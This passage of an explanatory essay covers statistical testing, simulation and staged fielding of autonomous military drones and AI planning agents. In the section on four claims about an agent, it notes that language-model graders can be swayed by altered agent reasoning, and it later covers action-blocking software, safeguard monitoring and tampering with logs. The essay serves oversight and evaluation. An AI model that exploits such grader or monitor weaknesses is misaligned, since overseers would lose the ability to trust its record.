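It is also unclear how much time the cuts save. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that independent assessments have found that operational testing does not cause undue delay or expense. Particular programmes may still be delayed, and former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cuts could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing independent oversight. The savings are substantial but amount to about 0.02% of the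 $1.5 trillion the Pentagon proposed to spend in 2027, and one failed weapon can waste far more. Warren and Norcross wrote that by May 2026 the Pentagon had provided neither a justification for the reorganisation nor the analysis of its effects that Congress had required. On the public evidence, there is a good case for faster testing, but little support for the claim that removing three-quarters of the office's civilian posts would achieve it.

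### The withdrawn reports

In late July 2026 the Pentagon took about 25 years of the office's annual reports off its public website, and readers now need a military access card to see them. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the official reason is that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American military weaknesses.

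This worry has some basis. One report that a radar struggles in heavy rain may be harmless, but a model given hundreds of them might find a weakness that several systems share. That is a better reason to withhold future reports than to remove old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy. The removal was also incomplete. POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, although the links to them were gone, and published its own links.

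The law limits how much the office can keep secret. Under the U.S. Code, if the director sends Congress a classified or restricted annual report, the director must also send an unclassified, unrestricted version. Defense News reports that the office must also by law publish its annual reports online. When findings are classified, members of Congress with clearance can still read them, but the public, outside researchers and smaller allies lose an independent account to compare with a manufacturer's claim of 100% success.

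Congress has begun to respond. Its defence act for 2026 had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". The section's heading in an earlier House version, listed by BillSponsor, mentioned only the deputy directors.

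## Designing tests for a stated claim

An outside reviewer can sometimes catch an overstated test result, but testers can prevent many of them by writing down what they want to show before the first flight. For the drone, the claim might look like this:

- The system is version 4 of the drone's software.
- The operating space is daytime flight over farmland and open woodland, in clear air, rain or fog, with vehicles up to five kilometres away.
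- The mission mix is 60% clear air, 25% rain and 15% fog.
- A failure is a missed military vehicle, or a report of one that isn't there.
- The failure rate must be below 2.5%, with 95% confidence.

The Department of Defense wants formal requirements to define which decisions the system has to make, what it must know to make them, how to judge whether a decision was good, and the conditions in which it has to decide.

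Suppose the testers left the operating space vague, and the drone failed three times in 120 flights, always in fog. The upper bound on its failure rate is 6.3%. Someone then suggests that the drone was never meant for fog. Excluding the 18 foggy flights leaves 102 successes in 102 flights and lowers the bound to 2.9%. Keeping the drone out of fog may well be sensible, but after almost any three failures, someone can find a category that contains all of them, so testers who narrow a claim this way should confirm it with new flights.

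The claim should also specify whether the limit applies to the average or to each group of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical railway system that must miss a person on the track no more than once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. A commander who needs the drone in fog has the same reason to ask for a separate limit for fog.

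Fixing the claim early prevents people from choosing it to suit the results, but the claim can still be a poor one, for example if it relies on a wrong guess about the mix of missions.

### Operational design domains

Makers of self-driving cars describe the operating space in an *operational design domain*, or ODD. It lists the conditions they designed the system for, such as kinds of road, weather and times of day. Owners are not supposed to use the system outside those conditions.

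An operational design domain (ODD) can improve test coverage by narrowing the claim to the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. If 15% of a drone's missions are foggy and nobody has tested it in fog, coverage is at most 85%. If its owners ban it from flying in fog, the same trials can cover all of the remaining missions. This works only if the owners enforce the ban, and even then fog can arrive after take-off.

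A list of permitted conditions doesn't show how often each one occurs, so Wiesbrock adds probabilities. In a model for automatic trains, the operational design domain (ODD) includes the type of track, its curves, the signals and the weather. There are too many combinations to list a probability for each, so the modeller estimates how common each value is on its own and describes how the values depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

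The dependencies can matter a lot. Suppose 15% of the drone's missions are foggy and 20% take place in the early morning. If the two were unrelated, 3% of missions would be both, or about four flights in 120. If half the foggy missions take place in the early morning, the figure is 7.5%, or nine flights.

Testers can then use *stratified sampling*, fixing the number of trials in each cell and choosing the details of each trial at random within it. With the mission mix above, 120 flights would be split into 72 in clear air, 30 in rain and 18 in fog. As the proof for proportional allocation showed, this is at least as likely to find a failure as choosing all 120 at random.

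The method reduces the error from an unrepresentative set of trials, but it can't supply conditions that the modeller left out, and its cells stay coarse unless testers refine them. The earlier experiment with pedestrian pictures supports the approach, but a future war is much harder to model than pedestrians in photographs.

### Reweighting results that already exist

Testers often inherit results from trials that somebody else chose. Wiesbrock shows how to correct them with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be

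(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) = 90.7%

Both testers would have reached this figure if they had weighted their results by the real proportions.

Reweighting requires no new trials, but it makes the result less precise. The first tester's estimate depends heavily on only 100 pictures of dogs. Its typical error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the real mix. The tester's 1,000 pictures therefore give about as precise an estimate as 335 random ones would.

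When testers are unsure of the mix of animals, they can also reweight the results to check how much the mix affects accuracy. The program's accuracy will be between 85% and 95% whatever the proportion of cats, as long as its accuracy on each animal stays the same. Reweighting can't show how accurate the program is on an animal that neither tester tried.

### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a less demanding buyer will accept any failure rate below 5%, and the drone's true rate is 2.5%. A test that allows no failures needs 59 flights, but the drone would pass it only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for a fairer test that allows some failures. Such a test needs about 384 flights to limit the risk of passing a drone that fails 5% of the time to 5%, and the risk of rejecting this drone to 20%.

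A *sequential test* can usually reach a decision sooner. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, testers keep track of how many times more likely the results so far would be if the drone failed 2.5% of the time than if it failed 5% of the time. Each success multiplies this ratio by 0.975/0.95, or about 1.026, and each failure halves it. For the same two risks, the testers accept the drone if the ratio reaches 16 and reject it if the ratio falls to about 0.21.

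A drone with no failures passes after 107 flights, and each failure delays acceptance by about 28 flights. Three failures in the first 20 flights would end the test. On average, the test takes roughly 250 flights if the drone fails 2.5% of the time and 150 if it fails 5% of the time. An unlucky series can run past 384 flights, so testers who have booked a range for a month also need a limit on the number of flights. They should include that limit when they calculate the risks.

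In a sequential test, the testers set both stopping thresholds before they begin, rather than stopping whenever the record looks good. The mathematics is well established, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that roboticists have used sequential methods to compare robots with fewer physical trials. But a sequential test only reduces the number of trials needed to control sampling error. If all the flights are over a dry range, the testers will reach a decision sooner, and that decision will apply only to the dry range.

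The Department of Defense also recommends "sequential testing", but it uses the term to mean building on earlier results to learn more about the system. This helps testers decide where to test next, but not when they may stop.

### Looking for failures

The methods above help testers estimate how often a system fails. Trials meant to find failures need a different design, and testers should decide before each flight which purpose it serves.

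Suppose the drone recognises a tank in fog at two kilometres and misses it at five. Testers can test it next at 3.5 kilometres, the midpoint. If the drone fails there, they try halfway between two and 3.5, and if it succeeds, they try halfway between 3.5 and five. Five such flights narrow the gap from three kilometres to less than 100 metres. This is a simple *adaptive search*, in which each result determines the next trial. It uses few flights on conditions where the outcome is almost certain.

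Testers can learn almost nothing about the drone's failure rate from the number of failures in this search. A drone with a limit of 2.6 kilometres would fail three of the five flights, and one with a limit of 4.4 kilometres would fail two. The second drone is far better, but both produce a mixture of successes and failures because the search tests distances closer and closer to each drone's limit. Testers can reweight the results of deliberately uneven trials to recover a failure rate if they chose each condition with a known probability, but a search like this one provides no such probabilities.

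The search also assumes that the drone fails everywhere beyond a single limit and that repeating a test gives the same result. The second assumption is often false near the limit. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a paper on obstacle avoidance by drones, reports that a simulated test in a difficult case may pass on one run and fail on the next. If a drone fails half the time at some range, a single flight there has an even chance of sending the search in the wrong direction, so testers should repeat flights close to the limit.

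When there are many conditions to vary, testers can use a second model to guide the search. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates how close a drone will come to an obstacle, which testers can use to screen many arrangements of obstacles for dangerous ones. However, the network can be wrong. It may give the same estimate for an arrangement and a rotated copy on a different leg of the flight, even though the drone may behave differently there.

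The best evidence for searching comes from *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), in which Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues tested a search-and-rescue drone system that their own group had built. They listed hazards, such as a pilot taking control at an awkward moment, and generated simulated flights that combined these events with different delays and disturbances. The scoring software classified 77 of the 11,160 flights as failures.

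Dividing 77 by 11,160 gives 0.7%, but this is not the drone's failure rate. Real pilots don't interrupt nearly every flight, and the researchers chose how many tests to run for each hazard. Some of the 77 also weren't failures. The researchers grouped the 77 into 11 problems, three of which were mistakes in the scoring rules. Of the other eight, one was a fault in the autopilot and seven were faults in how the system switched modes.

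The system's developers had found only one of those seven faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is strong evidence that a directed search can find faults that ordinary testing misses, though it comes from a single system.

A search can also refine a coarse cell, as one fault shows. When a pilot tried to take control during take-off, the drone ignored the command in every run with a short delay, in 65% of runs with a medium delay, and in none with a long delay. The researchers then found that the drone switches autopilot modes during take-off, and that it ignored the pilot every time in the first mode and never in the second. Dividing the mixed "take-off" cell by mode therefore produced two homogeneous cells.

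A search can therefore reduce the errors from missing conditions and coarse cells, but it leaves the failure rate unknown. Chambers and colleagues also acknowledge that an unsuccessful search does not show that there are no failures.

### Keeping scenarios from the developers

Suppose the drone fails on 5% of its missions, and its developers receive the 120 scenarios in advance. They would expect about six failures. They can add pictures of those scenes to the training data until the software handles all of them and the drone completes the official test without a failure. It may still fail on almost 5% of its missions. At that rate, it would have only a 0.2% chance of completing 120 new scenarios from the same mission mix without a failure.

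This can happen without cheating, because the developers' job is to fix known failures. Wiesbrock and Großmann argue that testers should specify their tests independently of the system's developers. Examples that developers set aside from their own collection have the same gaps as the rest of it. The Department of Defense similarly recommends government-owned simulators to keep evaluations separate from the developer's goals.

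Developers can't repair failures that testers keep secret from them. Testers can therefore give developers full details of the flights that search for failures, and withhold only the scenarios that will be used to estimate the failure rate. Once developers have seen a withheld scenario, testers should replace it.

Withholding test scenarios from developers helps keep the test representative of the system's missions. It doesn't solve the problem of small samples, and independent testers can also overlook a condition. The evidence for withholding scenarios is mostly indirect. For example, some robot models did well on familiar household tasks but grasped at the air when someone removed the bottle they were supposed to pick up, which shows how misleading a familiar test can be.

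### What simulation adds

Live flights are slow, and some would be too dangerous. In a simulator, testers can crash a drone a thousand times, repeat the same gust of wind exactly, and change one condition while holding everything else fixed. According to the Department of Defense, testers can examine huge numbers of situations only by using simplified methods, while the most accurate tests are too expensive to run for many situations. The department recommends using simulation to complement live testing, not replace it.

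An inaccurate simulator can miss real failures or produce failures that don't happen in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem *false confidence* and the second *false alarms*. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but a live flight can usually expose it. False confidence is harder to discover, because nobody can repeat a million simulated successes in live tests. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding possible failures than for showing that failures are rare.

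Running more simulations reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a wrong model of what the sensor sees. Suppose a million simulated flights produce no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.0003% on the failure rate. But suppose the simulator also makes camouflage nets slightly too thin, so the drone sees tanks through them that a real camera would miss half the time. If 5% of real missions involve nets, the true failure rate is at least 2.5%, more than 8,000 times the bound.

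The same is true of a wrong model of the enemy. If the programmers have the simulated opponent hide its tanks in woods, the drone may get very good at searching woods, but a real opponent could hide its tanks in barns.

### Comparing simulated and live results

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small self-driving car on indoor tracks with obstacles and ran the same tests in a simulator. They tried one driving system that used a camera and another that used a depth sensor. They also tried *mixed reality*, in which the real car drove on the real track while a computer added simulated obstacles to the car's sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

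| Driving system | Track | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | Hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | New room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor | Hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor | New room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in seven of 29 runs (24%) and the simulated car in five of 29 (17%). The totals were similar, but the failures occurred in different cases. The simulator predicted that the camera system would always fail on the hard track, which the real car completed every time, and it predicted success in both cases where the real car failed.

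The main cause was perception. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed the hard track every time, in simulation and in reality. Mixed reality did much better than simulation because the car still used its real sensors, but it is slower, since someone has to run a real car around a track.

With only eight runs in each set, a gap as large as four failures to none would occur about 8% of the time even if the real and simulated cars were equally reliable. The camera system's results on the hard track are much more difficult to attribute to chance.

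Other comparisons have been more favourable to simulation. Chambers and colleagues tried six of their simulated faults on a real drone, and four recurred, including one that nearly caused a crash. The other two involved a geofence (a virtual boundary that the drone should not cross), which the simulator apparently modelled badly. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) compared nine drone manoeuvres, each flown 20 times in simulation and 20 times in reality, and reported that overall performance was statistically equivalent. But this is weak evidence that there was no difference, because 20 runs of each kind would usually miss a drop in one manoeuvre's success rate from 90% to 70%.

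Testers should compare simulated and live results separately for each condition that matters to their claim. The Department of Defense also recommends checking that simulated results vary as much as live ones, and running the system's actual software in the simulator where practical. Running that software faster than real time can make the results less realistic if it was designed to run in real time.

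### Using live trials to correct a simulator

Badithela and colleagues found a way to use an imperfect simulator without assuming it is accurate. Testers run a large number of simulated trials and repeat a random selection of them in reality. They then correct the simulated success rate by the average difference between the paired results.

Suppose the drone succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated flights. The testers then fly 50 of those scenarios for real. The simulated drone succeeded in 48 of the 50. The real drone succeeded in 44, failing in four where the simulated one succeeded. The difference is eight percentage points, and subtracting it from 96% gives a corrected success rate of 88%.

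The 50 live flights alone would also give an estimate of 88%, but the correction reduces the typical error from 4.6 percentage points to about 3.8, which is what 72 live flights alone would achieve. Nearly all the remaining error comes from having only 50 pairs, so running another million simulations would barely reduce it.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up toys and kitchen items. It saved 20% to 25% of the physical trials when simulated and real results were reasonably well correlated, and none when the correlation was close to zero. In one test, they ran up to 50,000 simulated trials, but precision stopped improving after about 5,000. These savings are useful, but far smaller than one might expect from the number of simulated runs. The method corrects the simulator only for the mix of conditions in the paired trials, so if none of the 50 live flights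 involved a net, the error in the simulated nets would remain.

### A budget of 200 flights

Suppose the drone's testers are limited to 200 live flights. They divide 120 of them according to the mission mix to estimate the failure rate, and use the other 80 to search for failures near the limits of what the drone can do.

If all 120 estimating flights succeed, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 2.5%, just low enough to support the claim the testers wrote down at the start. Using all 200 flights for the estimate would have lowered the bound to 1.5%, so using the other 80 for the search raises it by one percentage point.

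In return, they may find a failure that is not apparent from the 2.5% figure. Suppose the drone misses every tank under a wet camouflage net but never fails otherwise, and such nets appear on one mission in 500. The 120 flights would then have a 79% chance of showing no failures, and even 200 randomly chosen flights would have a 67% chance. But an engineer who knows that the training data contained few pictures of nets can use the first search flights to test the drone against them. The remaining search flights can show whether dry nets cause the same problem, and at what range.

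If 30 of the 80 search flights fail, the combined record is 30 failures in 200 flights, or 15%, though the drone's true failure rate is 0.2%. The testers should therefore report separately that the drone fails on fewer than 2.5% of missions in the stated mix and that it can't see tanks under wet nets. A commander needs the second fact as well, because an enemy could exploit it.

The 2.5% bound applies only to the conditions that the 120 flights represent. If those conditions make up 95% of real missions, the worst-case bound for all missions is 7.3%. The 2.5% bound is also for the average failure rate across the tested conditions, so the rate in any one of them could be higher. The 18 flights in fog had no failures, but they alone would leave an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate in fog.

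Suppose the engineers fix the problem with nets by making the software report a tank on weaker evidence. The repaired drone finds the tanks in all 20 new flights over nets, but it now also mistakes farm machinery under tarpaulins for tanks, which makes it fail on 5% of its missions. The earlier 120 flights can't reveal this because they used the old software, and the 20 new flights can't because they were all over nets. Another 120 estimating flights, with new scenarios, would almost certainly include at least one failure.

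The testers should therefore search first, let the engineers make repairs, freeze the software, and only then fly the 120 estimating flights. If one of those fails, the bound rises to 3.9% and the drone has not met the claim. The engineers may be able to fix that fault too, but the testers would then need at least 119 more clean flights to support the original claim, and they have already used all 200 flights.

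## Staged fielding and narrower claims

The drone's 120 clean flights support a failure rate below 2.5% for one version of its software, in daylight, over farmland and open woodland. Suppose the army also wants an armed version that picks its own targets and attacks the wrong thing less than once in 10,000 attacks. Showing this would take 29,956 trials without a wrong attack, by the zero-failure formula.

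The army could give up on the armed drone, make narrower claims about what it can do, or restrict its use and collect the missing evidence while it is in service. The last two options usually go together, and both require a clear statement of what the existing evidence supports.

### Writing an assurance case

Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as having three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including why test results should hold in the field. They worry most about the argument, because an office can complete every required test without anyone asking whether the results apply outside the test.

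A short case for the unarmed drone, whose engineers have not repaired its problem with wet camouflage nets, might look like this:

- **Claim:** Version 4 of the software fails on fewer than 2.5% of daytime missions over farmland and open woodland, if 60% of them are in clear air, 25% in rain and 15% in fog.
- **Evidence:** The drone made 120 flights in that mix without a failure. In 80 separate flights, testers looking for faults found that it misses tanks under wet nets.
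- **Argument:** Testers chose the 120 flights at random within each kind of weather. The developers had not seen the scenes, and nobody has changed the software since.
- **Unknown:** The failure rate in fog alone could be as high as 15%. Nobody has flown the drone at night, over towns or against an enemy who has studied it. If 5% of real missions fall outside the tested conditions, the overall failure rate could be 7.3%.

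An officer who expects more fog than this can see at once that the 2.5% no longer applies. But a well-organised case can still be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly safety assessments can fail, even when the approval process is thorough and expensive.

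### Four claims about an agent

Richard and colleagues found that documented test methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent gives sound advice" for AI agents that help plan operations. They think testing could support four narrower claims, although many of the methods are new and nobody has validated them in military command.

The first claim is that the agent is trustworthy in one limited role. An army might approve an agent only to draft fuel deliveries for one brigade, using three named databases. Testers could then sample problems from that role, much as makers of self-driving cars sample from an operational design domain. Richard and colleagues warn that this is harder in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed. The claim also doesn't cover other tasks, such as planning ambulance routes for an officer who is short of staff.

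The second is that testers can recognise a bad plan from the whole sequence of actions, even when the final answer looks fine. A tester who read the full log of the earlier fuel plan would see that the agent ignored a message about a damaged bridge. Reading logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models as graders. In the first benchmark of such graders with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when the instructions are reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these graders to decide which logs people should read, but not to certify a system. Even expert readers may disagree about whether a plan was good.

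The third claim is that separate software will block certain actions. For example, it could stop the agent from reassigning any unit on a protected list without an officer's approval. Engineers can check a rule like this far more thoroughly than they can check the agent's judgement. But the rule has to be exact, and "keep the brigade supplied" is too vague to enforce this way, so an agent could obey every rule and still send the fuel to the wrong battalion.

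The fourth is that testers know how much the agent's behaviour varies between identical runs. If it normally completes 45 of 50 standard tasks, chance alone would typically move that count by about two, so 43 successes next month would be unremarkable, but 37 would need an explanation. Many evaluations lack this baseline. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between runs. A baseline helps testers notice changes in an agent's behaviour, but it may not reveal errors the agent makes consistently.

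An agent that meets all four claims may do much less than its buyers hoped. Widening its role requires more evidence, some of which can come only from use.

### Graded autonomy

In 2020, Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed that militaries copy the way hospitals train surgeons when a system is too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate convincingly. Hospitals have a similar problem because new surgeons can't learn to operate safely without operating on people. A trainee starts with low-risk tasks under supervision. During harder cases, the supervisor asks what the trainee would do. As the answers and the work prove sound, the trainee gets harder tasks and less supervision.

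Under this proposal, called graded autonomy with limited capability fielding, a military first approves only the least risky useful capability. While the system does that job, it records the decisions it would have made with its other capabilities. Porter and colleagues call these *shadow decisions*. In their example, an autonomous fighter has finished software for attacking equipment electronically, but is approved only for reconnaissance. It records when it would have attacked, and evaluators study the records before allowing such attacks. At first, a person must approve each one.

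For the armed drone, the stages might look like this. The figures for stages 2 to 4 are the numbers of failure-free trials needed to show failure rates below 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Stage | What the drone may do | Supervision | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report vehicles in the tested conditions | An analyst checks every report, and a sample of images without one | 120 clean test flights |
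| 2 | Report directly to the unit | An analyst checks a random tenth of missions | 299 fully checked missions with no failure |
| 3 | Attack targets that a person has approved | A person approves every attack | 2,995 shadow attacks with no wrong target, and live tests of the weapon and the abort command |
| 4 | Attack by itself inside a marked area | A supervisor can abort | 29,956 attack decisions with no wrong target |

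At ten decisions a day, qualifying for stage 4 would take more than eight years, and a software update could restart the count. The army should be prepared to stay at stage 3 permanently.

Shadow decisions also have a limit that Salako and Muhammad describe for self-driving cars. If a safety monitor brakes and no collision follows, the log can't be used to tell whether braking was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model of the other drivers. Experts can judge from the drone's stored image whether its intended target was a tank, but they can't see how the other tanks would have reacted to the first explosion or what the drone would have done next. Shadow decisions are therefore good evidence of how well a drone recognises targets, but weaker evidence of how it would carry out a whole attack.

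A simple backup can reduce the danger at every stage. Porter and colleagues describe US Air Force software that takes control from a less tested program if an aircraft does something forbidden, such as crossing a boundary. A human operator can also take control if there is enough time.

### A programme that tests in stages

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, have been tested in a similar progression. In February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A flew to a dedicated test area using basic flight software and switched to its mission software only once it was there. Anduril also flew with inert weapons before any live firing, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness*. In April, a new experimental unit of ordinary operators, rather than only engineers and test pilots,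 flew and maintained the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

Live firing began in July. General Atomics' rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A, later fired a missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The next step is a validation event in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

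These are stages of testing and early use by operators, and the aircraft have not yet entered combat service. The Air Force has also bought faster than it has tested. It awarded production contracts in June (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*), before the first live shot. By September it planned a fleet of at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Ordering early can be sensible, because aircraft take years to build and the Air Force can still restrict what they do on delivery. But commanders with hundreds of new aircraft are likely to press for fewer restrictions.

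### How far a clean record reaches

A larger fleet also takes less time to use up the amount of further operation that a record without mishaps can justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate this amount, which they call the *confidence horizon*, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Their method starts from the assessor's confidence that a safety function has no dangerous fault, which is plausible only for a simple function.

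Suppose assessors are 92% confident that the device keeping the armed drone inside its area has no such fault. After 1,000 flights without a breach, they can be at least 95% confident that the next 5,000 will also have none. If they had started at 82%, the same record would justify that confidence for only the next 1,000 flights.

Ten drones that fly for two months without a breach accumulate 20 drone-months of experience, which supports another 100. The same ten drones would take ten months to fly those 100 drone-months, but a fleet of 50 would take only two. If a fleet grows at a steady rate from nothing, its total flying grows with the square of time. The total can rise to six times its present level, which it reaches when the fleet has been flying for √6, or about 2.45, times as long as it has now. A year of clean flying then supports about another year and a half, instead of the five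 years it would support for a fleet of constant size.

Under this method, a single breach eliminates the confidence. The record also counts only if the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict safety in winter.

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects this approach. In the abstract of the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that using early mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, even when the argument starts from a system that is "probably perfect". The objection has some merit, because people near the drone's first flights are exposed to it before it has a safety record, and by the assessors' own figures there is an 8% chance that the device is faulty.

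Koopman would rely on the safety case rather than the number of uneventful miles. For the drone, that could mean giving a reason at each stage why nobody should be hurt if the software is wrong. At stage 1, the reason is that an analyst can catch the mistake if the drone reports a tractor as a tank. But an analyst who checks only the drone's reports will never see a tank it missed, and soldiers who rely on the drone could drive into an ambush. The unit should therefore keep its other scouts at first, and the analyst should also check some images in which the drone reported nothing.

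### Recording and monitoring in service

All of this requires good records. Porter and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need built-in equipment to record data about themselves and a secure way to send it to evaluators. Human observers can't write everything down, and two scenes that look alike to a person may be different inputs to the software. The drone should record its images, its intermediate steps, its decisions and its shadow decisions. Salako and Muhammad would also log the software version and the operating conditions, so that assessors can tell different circumstances apart. The records need protection because an enemy might read them to learn how the drone makes decisions, or alter them to corrupt its future training.

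The drone can also check whether conditions are outside the range that testers covered. If fog cuts visibility below the lowest tested level, the drone can warn its operator or fly home. This check works only for conditions that the drone measures, so a new paint pattern on enemy tanks would not trigger it.

Evaluators should therefore also monitor the safeguards, since a safeguard can get worse before anyone is hurt. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft that taxis using a learned vision system and counts how often a safeguard fails to disconnect that system when it should. In one worked example, the updated risk exceeds the target even though there may have been no harm. For the drone, a rise in the number of false reports that analysts catch would be a similar warning.

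### When evidence expires

Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that officials make repeatedly. They recommend setting conditions for when evidence expires and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The drone's approval might lapse after six months, after any software change, after a move to a new region, or after the enemy captures one.

Testing everything again after each small change would be wasteful. Richard and colleagues suggest rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update, and plans that set out a narrow range of changes for advance approval, as the US regulator allows for medical devices. They also suggest reopening the approval when a system's behaviour changes, but don't specify how large a change should trigger this.

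A lower threshold for triggering a review would catch smaller changes in the failure rate but cause more false alarms. Suppose analysts fully check 100 random missions a month, and six or more failures trigger a review. If the drone still fails 2.5% of the time, this threshold will cause a false alarm in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the failure rate rises to 10%, the first month's check has a 94% chance of triggering a review. If it rises only to 5%, the chance is 38%.

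A change of use can be harder to notice than a change of software. If a unit starts aiming artillery with the drone's reports, the code stays the same, but a false report can now get someone killed. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that developers keep a record of each autonomous capability, listing its intended uses, its risks and the people responsible at each stage of its life, and update the record whenever the intended use changes.

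### Supervisors who stop looking

Staged fielding relies on people noticing mistakes. Richard and colleagues review research showing that as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisors pay less attention and are less prepared to step in. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the system may be very good, or the officers may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues would record how often officers reject a recommendation, and why. Officers may also notice a mistake and not report it, especially when they are busy or think someone will blame them.

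The army could estimate how much its analysts miss by planting known errors in the material they review. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors and find 40 real ones, the total number of real errors is probably about 50. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Without such a check, a drop in reported errors could mean that the analysts are tired.

### Peacetime records in wartime

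Even a perfect record of peacetime missions may be a poor predictor of performance in war. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a safe record in one setting should count in another. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones.

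A commander can't make that assumption about a move from exercises to war, because an enemy will be trying to make the drone fail. The peacetime record still shows that the motors, radios and basic recognition work, but it provides almost no evidence of how the drone will perform against a real enemy. A cautious army would therefore move its drones back a stage when fighting begins, even though that is when its commanders most want them to do more.

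### Urgent need and the ethics of testing

Porter and colleagues accept that militaries "cannot wait for perfect solutions", since they are already fielding these systems. Waiting can be the worse choice, as in the earlier example of a unit losing soldiers to ambushes. But urgency only changes how much risk is acceptable and adds no evidence. A commander might reasonably move the drone to stage 3 after 299 clean shadow attacks instead of 2,995. The order should then state that the upper bound on wrong attacks is 1% instead of 0.1%, name the person who accepted it, and set a date when the permission ends.

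Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that rigorous testing is a moral duty. They apply the just war tradition, which concerns when and how states may fight, to how states prepare for war. In their view, a state may develop AI weapons to protect its people, but deploying them too early risks killing innocent people and accidentally starting or escalating a war. They therefore argue that testing should continue throughout a weapon's life, with some tests repeated in each new environment. They support gradual deployment and would compare each weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same task.

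Regan and Davidovic add a second duty: to avoid frightening other states into skipping their own tests. Rivals can't see how capable a weapon's software is, so they may assume the worst and rush to field their own weapons. Regan and Davidovic want states to stop boasting of decisive advantages and to publish how they test.

One objection to long testing is that a state under attack owes its citizens protection now, and that delay favours a less careful enemy. Comparing the drone with the alternatives partly answers this, because an imperfect drone may still be better than sending soldiers on foot. But that comparison requires some evidence of how the drone performs.

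The second duty faces a different objection. If nobody can see inside a rival's software, nobody can easily check its promise to test that software. Regan and Davidovic suggest letting outsiders watch a weapon operate, which would help a little, although a state could choose an easy demonstration. The first duty doesn't depend on what rivals do, because a badly tested weapon endangers its owner's soldiers and nearby civilians.
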